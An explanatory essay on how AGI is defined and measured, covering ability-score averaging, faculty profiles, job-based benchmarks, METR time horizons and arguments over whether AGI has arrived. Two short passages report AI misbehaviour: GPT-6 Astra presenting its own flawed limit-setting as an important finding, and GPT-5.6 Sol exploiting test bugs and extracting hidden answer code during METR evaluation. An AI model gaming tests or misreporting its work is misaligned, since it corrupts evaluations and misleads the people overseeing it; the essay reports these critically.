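and its tenth root is 0.157, or 16%. But the paper says that scores run from 0 to 100, and on that scale a floor of one millionth would give about 10%. The published figure matches only if the scores run from 0 to 1. Other floors would give very different results.

| Memory-storage score in place of zero | GPT-5's geometric mean |
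|---|---|
| 0% (no floor) | 0% |
| 0.000001% | 10% |
| 0.0001% (the published figure) | 16% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 1% | 39% |

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence that a test could detect, but no memory test can distinguish a score of one millionth from zero, or probably even from a tenth of a percent. The geometric mean of GPT-5's other nine scores is 59%, not far below their arithmetic mean of 64%, so almost all of the drop from 58% to 16% comes from the one zero and the floor value that replaces it.

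The combined measure has a similar weakness, because its result depends on the range of exponents chosen. GPT-5's mean is close to zero for most exponents below zero, so its 24% comes almost entirely from the exponents between 0 and 1. The average over that half alone would be about 46%. Fourati chose the range from −1 to 1 as a compromise between rules that hide failures and rules that let one failure wipe out everything else, which is a sensible aim.

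He supports the combined measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were about 10% or 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its makers made the puzzles. Later models scored close to 100% on the same benchmark, which a model could do without having any long-term memory.

The choice of rule matters much less when a system has no near-total failures. Fourati also combined the results of 17 ordinary benchmarks for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The model's lowest score was 23.4%, on hard competition mathematics, and its combined measure was 67%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 72%.

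Fourati also argues from human psychology that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and that poor working memory can hold back reasoning. These findings show that abilities are connected in people, but not that a mind lacking one of them has no general intelligence. Henry Molaison, an American who lost most of his ability to form new memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests. He could hold a conversation, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. If someone who could store no new memories scored zero for that ability, a geometric mean would make their overall score zero, the same as a pocket calculator's. An arithmetic mean would avoid this, but it would hide the deficit that kept them from living alone.

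Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task. A system with no long-term memory can translate a letter but would struggle to manage a project for six months. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part. That comparison supports Fourati's approach better than it supports their own total score. They recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total.

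### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework has no total. Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and Legg, list ten faculties, eight of which are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

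The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list and would report it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of their score, and leaving it out would raise GPT-5's average from 58% to 61%.

The system first attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty, some easy for people and some hard. The tasks should be kept private, and an outside body should check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats for each faculty.

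The result is a profile that would show, for example, that a system beats 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at memory, so testers don't have to decide how much strong reasoning makes up for weak memory. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle with at least some real-world situations. They also want testers to report how uncertain each figure is, since a model can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

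They describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. If the abilities were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be. They are in fact related, and if each pair had a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), the figure would be one in eleven. Such a system would therefore be a better all-rounder than the great majority of people, which is a higher standard than "above the median" suggests.

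The framework still lacks most of its tests. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems, and they say that good benchmarks are particularly scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Even with a complete profile, someone would still have to choose a cut-off for AGI. Requiring a system to reach the median in every faculty means judging it by its worst result, which is the strictest of Fourati's rules.

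### A human yardstick for machines

A test that measures one ability in people may measure a different one in a machine. Repeating a list of 20 digits is hard for people because they have to hold the digits in mind, but a language model can still access the digits in its input. A perfect score would therefore be weak evidence about its working memory.

Low scores can mislead in the same way. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes, is supposed to measure reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the patterns as written descriptions instead of pictures, which put them ahead of most people. For those models, the picture version largely tested visual perception. These results support a 2023 warning by Morris and colleagues that researchers would need to check whether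 psychological tests suit computers before relying on them.

The list may be wrong for machines. Burnell and colleagues think that some parts of human thinking probably don't matter for AI, and that machines will probably develop abilities that aren't on the list. Some systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and many produce images directly. The framework doesn't count lidar but includes forgetting, which helps people by clearing out old information and may be less useful to a machine with plenty of storage.

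The best argument for scoring AI against a list of human abilities is that people built most jobs, tools and institutions around those abilities, so a machine that lacks one will probably struggle somewhere. This is plausible for planning and memory, but Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers have not yet shown how a weakness in each ability affects practical work. Performance in actual jobs would be more direct evidence.

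Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the human standard altogether. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution shaped it for the tasks that kept people alive. Walking feels easier to us than chess, yet programming a computer to play chess turned out to be much easier than making a robot walk. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computer programs play far better, so they consider him good at chess only by the low standards of humans. They also argue that calling human intelligence general is circular, because people first define generality as whatever humans can do.

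Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which covers every computable environment. They say that a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can master only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Their point about people seems right, but it does little to weaken the scores, because Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a machine can match an educated adult, and the answer doesn't depend on whether that adult is called "general".

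Goldfeder and colleagues expect to be accused of quibbling over a word, but they think the word matters because it encourages researchers to copy people instead of building systems to do what people can't. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem. The theorem is a good objection to the goal of building a machine that excels at everything computable, but most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to find, and nobody needs to solve them. The theorem also doesn't rule out one system being good at a very wide range of useful tasks, and the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that this is possible.

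Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming for superhuman adaptable intelligence, a system that can learn to beat people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would measure how fast it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's idea of learning efficiency. But somebody would have to decide which tasks are important. They call OpenAI's definition impossible to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing, and their own goal has the same problem.

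### Notebooks and search engines

Tools make it harder to tell which ability a test has measured. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz tests its searching rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test whole systems, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts work, and would give the human sample the same tools. Morris and colleagues thought that whether people should have tools might depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person driving a modern car with safety aids, because that is what it would replace.

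Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use one ability to make up for the lack of another. A model can seem to remember a project because its developers feed the whole record back to it each time, but this is expensive and breaks down over days or weeks as the record grows. A search engine can supply facts that a model would otherwise get wrong, but it doesn't give the model any memory of its own experience.

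People use workarounds too. A doctor who writes notes after each appointment doesn't need to remember every patient, and most people would consider the notes part of doing the job well. A model that keeps files and consults them the next day is doing something similar, and the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harnesses showed how much such support can matter. But a doctor also becomes more skilled by seeing patients, whereas a model that keeps adding files may be no more skilled than on its first day. A good memory test would therefore check whether the system improves with experience as well as whether it can look up what happened.

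Giving credit for good notes could greatly change a system's overall score, depending on how the grader averages the results. Fourati raised GPT-5's memory-storage score from 0% to 30% and left its other scores unchanged. If a grader gave GPT-5 that much credit for keeping good notes, its arithmetic mean would rise from 58% to 61%, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

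## Scoring AI against paid human work

By OpenAI's definition, an AGI would need little human help and would "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This seems more practical than a list of mental abilities, because employers care more about whether the work gets done. But the definition is harder to check than it sounds, because the same AI can pass or fail depending on how someone turns government figures on occupations, tasks and wages into a score.

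### What "most economically valuable work" leaves open

"Most" could mean most tasks, most occupations or most wages. Suppose an economy has five jobs, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time, and employers pay $100 million a year in wages. An AI does some of the tasks better than the people who do them now.

| Job | Yearly wages | Tasks the AI does better | Wages for those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
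| Translator | $5m | 9 of 10 | $4.5m |
| Bookkeeper | $10m | 9 of 10 | $9m |
| Customer-service agent | $10m | 8 of 10 | $8m |
| Nurse | $45m | 3 of 10 | $13.5m |
| Builder | $30m | 1 of 10 | $3m |
| Total | $100m | 30 of 50 | $38m |

The AI passes by task count because it is better at 60% of the tasks, but it fails by wage share because those tasks account for only 38% of the wages. The result by occupation depends on whether the AI must do most or all of a job's tasks. It does most of the tasks in three of the five jobs but can't do all of them in any job.

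Someone who thinks AGI concerns only mental work might leave out nursing and building. The AI's share of the remaining wages would then be 86%, which passes easily. OpenAI's wording makes no exception for physical work, but Todd thinks mental and physical work are worth tracking separately. An AI that did most remote work at a skilled person's cost or less could earn enough to pay for much more AI research. One that also did most physical work more efficiently than people would make human labour economically obsolete.

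Supervision can change the result too. If a person had to check everything the AI did in bookkeeping, it would hardly be "highly autonomous" there. Without the nine bookkeeping tasks, the AI would be better than people at 21 of 50 tasks, or 42%, and would fail even when scored by task count.

"Outperform" is just as vague. Many customers would accept a slightly worse translation at a hundredth of the price, and few would pay ten times as much for a slightly better one. Todd takes the definition to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. This test is sensible because employers weigh quality, cost and supervision together, but nobody can observe their choice until the AI is on sale and they have had time to try it.

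Wages also change in response to AI. If competition from the AI cut translators' total pay from $5 million to $1 million, the AI's share of all wages would fall from 38% to 36%, even though it could still do the same tasks. A score based on wage share would therefore have to use wages from a fixed date before AI had much effect on them.

### Tests made from real jobs

Nobody can test an AI on the whole economy, so researchers test it on samples of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation.

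Experts from the same occupation then compare the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. In 2025 the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons, and scores were rising roughly in a straight line. That was a year before GPT-6 Astra, and current models would surely do better.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out at about the same time and gave a very different impression. It tested AI agents, which are models that work through a task by themselves using software tools, on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture and video production. Human reviewers compared the AI's finished project with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%.

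These results are also old, but model age can't explain the gap between "just under half" and 2.5%, since both groups tested models from the same year. A GDPval task usually requires one document and comes with the material needed to write it. A freelance project may require a set of drawings or a finished animation, and one corrupt file can make the whole delivery useless. About 46% of the failed projects were below professional standard, and 36% were incomplete or malformed.

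*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more fields than either. More than 250 industry experts helped develop its over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, which are based on the US government's classification of occupations but leave out physical industries. A program scores each result from 0 to 1, with partial credit. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, explains that only a 1 counts as a full pass. In June 2026, agents on average fully passed less than 1% of the tasks in the hardest tier.

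In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy or from an official list. They point out that AI has very uneven effects, and that a top model like Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Their own benchmark covers fields such as chip design and finance and deliberately omits government and real estate. Their firm has an interest in promoting the benchmark, but this selection makes sense for customers who want to know where better models will matter most. The selection doesn't suit OpenAI's definition, because "most" work includes a lot of work for which nobody would buy the best model.

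### Why one model gets such different scores

The scores in the table come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model. OSWorld tests computer use. In the original 2024 version, agents had to complete tasks such as editing a spreadsheet by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, and people completed about 72% of the tasks. Astra spends roughly 40 minutes per task on the newer OSWorld 2.0. AutomationBench tests the automation of business work, and OpenAI lists it under professional work instead of computer use.

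| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 70.2% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6% | 55.5% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 26.9% | 41.4% |

Part of the spread comes from how the tests give credit. The OSWorld figures are partial scores, so an agent gets some credit for a half-finished task. Suppose a task has 20 details to get right and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial score would be 95%, but it would get all 20 right in only 36% of attempts, and that would be its score on a test that gave credit only for perfect work.

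Scores also depend on which tasks a test includes. The OSWorld figures cover only tasks that an agent can do without internet access. Tests also differ in difficulty, and a score near the middle of the range can often change more than one near either end. Opus 5 is 2.4 points behind Astra on OSWorld 2.0 but 14.5 points behind on AutomationBench. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the OSWorld score rose by about a tenth, while the AutomationBench score more than doubled.

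Astra's scores therefore don't show that it is nearly twice as good at operating a computer as at business work. People scored almost the same on the original OSWorld as Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, but the tasks and the scoring have changed, so the similar scores don't show that Astra has matched people.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used a more meaningful pass mark. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 65%, and that a person who submitted work of that quality would have had to revise it or start again. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the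 runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This was reasonable, and Epoch now partly automates such charts in its daily work, but the average therefore leaves out a task the AI had learned to do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that both next-generation models still fell short of the employee standard.

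### METR's time horizon

METR, the evaluation group that sets an expert standard for AGI, measures tasks by how long people need to complete them. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR first has people do the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. For some tasks it has no reliable times, so it uses experts' estimates.

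The model then attempts each task six times, and METR checks the results for cheating. Next, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time people need, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%.

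GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online post summarising METR's results. Those two points determine the rest of the curve, with k at about 0.81.

| Time people need | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
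| 40 hours | 9% |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes the horizon more than five times shorter. On the same curve, GPT-5 would reach 99% only on tasks that take people about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. The 50% figure is of little use to an employer who needs work to be right nearly every time.

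A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. If users could tell in advance which tasks were in the first group, they could rely on the model for those.

Horizons have grown very quickly since GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, along with a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added longer tasks to the test in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that Astra can now finish tasks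 that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year.

### How much the horizon can show

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. METR's enlarged task set of January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more. Cotra gives the estimate for Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

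The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also depends on the shape of the curve used to estimate them. In March 2026 METR found that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to one model, the ratio between its two horizons would shrink by about two-thirds.

Doubling the length of a task doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons was probably less impressive than it looked.

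Cheating is a newer problem. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and in one task extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and the horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. It seems right to count them as failures, because an employer would not pay for an answer copied from the answer key.

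The most important limit is that METR's original tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a program can mark. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful.

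Data from inside AI companies supports this. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, working without human help, complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The tasks they complete about half the time are therefore far shorter than a working week. Success also varies widely by task, since the agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models).

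Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons like METR's greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that, at 80% success, they are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data for matching models. He is probably right that they exaggerate, but the figure of 33 is unreliable because he estimated the models' METR horizons from a separate index of AI capabilities instead of using METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks might also be impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length.

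### Why a passing score may not replace a worker

Test makers have to decide what a good answer is before anyone attempts the task. In many jobs, figuring that out is a large part of the work. A client who asks for "a better website" may want more customers, and may discover what they dislike only after seeing a draft. An AI could be excellent at building whatever someone specifies and still be a poor substitute for a person who finds out what to build.

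Employees also know things that nobody has written down, such as why the firm dropped its last supplier or which customer always pays late. The people METR timed lacked this knowledge, and METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. It warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what someone who knows the project well does in eight hours. Firms could close some of this gap by giving models more information. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better on GDPval when they received more context.

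Someone also has to answer for mistakes. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose their licence, so a firm may keep the engineer even if an AI does all the calculations. The firm would then pay the engineer to check the work and take responsibility for it, which no benchmark score includes.

Many jobs also have steps that no computer test covers. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but only by a definition limited to intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. He notes that in most jobs, using a computer is one task among many. An estate agent's AI might write the listing and answer every email, but somebody still has to show buyers round the house.

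The usual reply is that firms can reorganise the work instead of replacing workers one at a time. In the invented economy, the AI does eight of a customer-service agent's ten tasks. A firm with ten agents could give those eight tasks to the AI and keep two agents for the remaining work, so it would need eight fewer agents even though the AI couldn't do any agent's whole job.

This works only if the firm can separate the tasks. A nurse who washes a patient may notice a rash, decide that it matters and tell a doctor, all within a few minutes. If a hospital gave the decisions to an AI, somebody would still have to notice the rash and describe it. Customer service is probably easier to divide, but someone who hasn't dealt with the customer before may still find it hard to do the two remaining tasks well.

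The savings also depend on how long checking the AI's work takes. Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an AI gets it right 80% of the time. If checking takes one hour and the person redoes every failure from scratch, the person spends an average of 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.8 hours, per task and can do more than twice as much. If checking takes three hours, the average is 3.8 hours and the AI saves almost no time. Checking is quick when a computer can test the result, as with much software, and slow when the checker has to repeat most of the reasoning.

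OpenAI has already reorganised its research in this way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. The researchers write more code and run more experiments than before, though the company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much. OpenAI is an unusually favourable case, because its staff build the agents and much of their work is software. A hospital or a building firm would have to change far more to get the same benefit.

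## How the definition decides whether AGI is past, present or future

A model that doubles a researcher's output but can't replace the researcher falls short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Much weaker models qualified years ago under looser definitions. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the chatbots of 2023 were AGI. Todd considered far more capable models in early 2026 and concluded that AGI had not arrived. They disagree more about how much a system must do to count as AGI, and less about what the models can do.

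### The verdicts side by side

A week after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. The table below adds the main definitions of AGI and uses results up to December 2026. For example, Nvidia's Jensen Huang described AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a $1 billion company, according to Fortune (2026).

| Definition or test | Best public systems | Main evidence |
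|---|---|---|
| Handles almost any task put to it in words (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | Arguably true since 2023, at a modest level of skill |
| Passes for human in a typed conversation (Turing) | Met | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 fooled ordinary judges, though experts might do better |
| Learns unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people (Chollet) | Arguably met | Up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, if earlier training doesn't count as practice |
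| Matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks (Morris and colleagues) | Untested | No agreed list of tasks |
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | No published total since GPT-5's 57% or 58% |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not met | Much of that work is physical |
| Does nearly all desk work as well as an expert, including projects lasting months (METR) | Not met | Astra finishes some week-long tasks, but not reliably |
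| Completes eight of ten set tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met | The bet runs to the end of 2027 |
| Creates a $1 billion company (Huang) | Untested | No known example of an AI doing so alone |
| Makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen (Wozniak) | Untested | Astra's published scores are for computer work |
| Changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did (Karnofsky) | Not met | No change on that scale so far |

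AI does best under definitions that require good answers, and worst under those that require it to sustain a long project or do physical work. It probably doesn't meet Hendrycks and colleagues' standard either, because a model that still scores zero for storing memories can't score above 90%.

Newer models have since raised the best scores on Humanity's Last Exam and in ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, but many of the gaps in the AGI Society's comparison remain. OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026). A result would have been useful evidence, though even a perfect score would have covered only desk work. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told ACS, an Australian computing society, that the G in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test".

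### The case that AGI has already arrived

Before large language models, an AI system did only the jobs its engineers had planned for, and a program with several skills needed training data for each. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that language models are different in kind, because a user can describe a new task and get an answer at once. One of their examples is a request for "equiantonyms", which they define as opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". They wrote that by 2023 the leading models could competently do "pretty much any information task" that people can do, provided that someone can put it into words and score the answer.

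In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas explains why training on one task should have such wide effects. To predict the next word of a physics lecture or a detective story, a model needs some physics, or some idea of who had a motive. He therefore calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it gives a system much broader abilities. He sees no separation between language and reasoning in the models, whereas in people, brain damage can destroy speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess.

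Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare these models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable and had very little memory. Later computers were far better, but people still regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it for many kinds of calculation. By this reasoning, the false citations and arithmetic mistakes that models made in 2023 were defects in an early AGI, and a machine without any defects would be a superintelligence.

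The comparison is helpful, but it makes the chatbots of 2023 look more capable than they were. ENIAC's main limits were speed and memory, so more hardware and time would have overcome them. More time would not have helped a 2023 chatbot with a long project it couldn't manage. The word "competently" was also generous, given that Hendrycks and colleagues later scored GPT-4 at 27%.

Marcus (2023) replied a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, recalling older false alarms such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. The objection is weak because Minsky was predicting what machines would do, while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing machines that anyone could try.

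By February 2026, the case that AGI had arrived could rest on skill as well as breadth. In a comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models already have human-level intelligence. They come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They judge machines as we judge other people. We decide whether a colleague understands something from what they say and do, without looking inside their head, and we become more confident as the evidence builds up.

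Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the comment's three levels of evidence. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next includes gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. The four researchers thought models had reached the first two, which is more than we ask of most people before calling them intelligent. Since then, OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations has given AI a good claim to the highest level too, though an unreleased model produced it.

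Much of their argument concerns what general intelligence does not require. It can't require perfection or mastery of every subject, because no person has either. It can't require movement, because the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. It also doesn't require acting without instructions, and a passage in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* compares the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because many of the conditions that would exclude current models would also exclude some person whom everyone considers intelligent.

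### Uneven, forgetful and slow to learn

The comment doesn't keep to one standard. It starts by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. The philosopher Daniel Story, replying on Daily Nous, notes that this standard is based on humans, yet the comment dismisses the demand for a body as human-centred bias. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, similarly objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could be intelligent in a broad sense without being able to do almost everything people can.

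Unevenness also makes it risky to judge machines as we judge people. Someone who passes a law exam can nearly always do many related things that the exam didn't cover, because human abilities tend to go together. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that this inference is unsafe for a model tuned to the exam. In Todd's examples from early 2026, models that did expert-level mathematics were worse than almost anyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, or at running a vending machine while customers tried to cheat it. Models can now handle much longer tasks, but the problem remains. Huxiu describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months.

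The philosopher Tim Maudlin takes this further on Daily Nous. He imagines a vast table with a prepared reply to every possible typed message. The table would behave exactly like an intelligent person without being intelligent, so behaviour is evidence of intelligence only in light of what we know about how it was produced. He accepts that no such table could exist. His example also bears more on whether a machine thinks than on what it can do, because the table would still be useful to an employer who needed only the replies.

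Models are also poor at learning on the job. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks this and their inflexible long-term memory explain why they do worse at long, open-ended projects even when they beat experts at single tasks. This is a strong objection to the claim that models meet OpenAI's definition, because most jobs require people to improve with experience. It is a weaker objection to the *Nature* comment, because Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories but was still intelligent by any ordinary standard.

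The third common complaint is that models need far too much data. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, and Elisa Freschi, another philosopher on Daily Nous, infers that children recognise patterns while models rely on quantity. The *Nature* comment replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two are equal at chess, but most people would bet on the faster learner if both took up an unfamiliar game. Models have weakened the complaint by learning new games in ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people. They needed an enormous amount of training before they could learn that quickly, and Chollet's definition and the comment differ mainly on whether to count that training.

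### How wording moves a forecast

Forecasts are just as sensitive to definitions. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the median answers as 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

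This 69-year gap is inconsistent because occupations are made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation of labour also requires businesses to deploy the machines. But both survey groups were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, so deployment shouldn't account for the gap.

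The likelier cause is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on how it is presented. "Every task" is abstract, whereas the researchers who got the occupations question had just estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about such hard cases may well have made full automation seem further away.

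Respondents who gave the chance for a stated year also tended to produce later dates than those who named the year by which the chance would reach 50%. Sarma and colleagues estimated that framing can shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years even under a single definition.

These medians are far too old to use as current forecasts, but they show how much wording matters. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the median for tasks moved 13 years closer. Changing "task" to "occupation" made about five times as much difference. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who worked in the same organisations and looked at the same data, still often reached very different conclusions.

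### The "weakly general AI" question

One way to prevent such confusion is to name the exact tests. Metaculus, a website where people make forecasts and get scored on them, asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI system". A single system has to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, such as the Winogrande collection
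- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or say what is happening in the game. This rules out four separate programs behind one interface, but not a single network that a company has trained on exactly these tasks.

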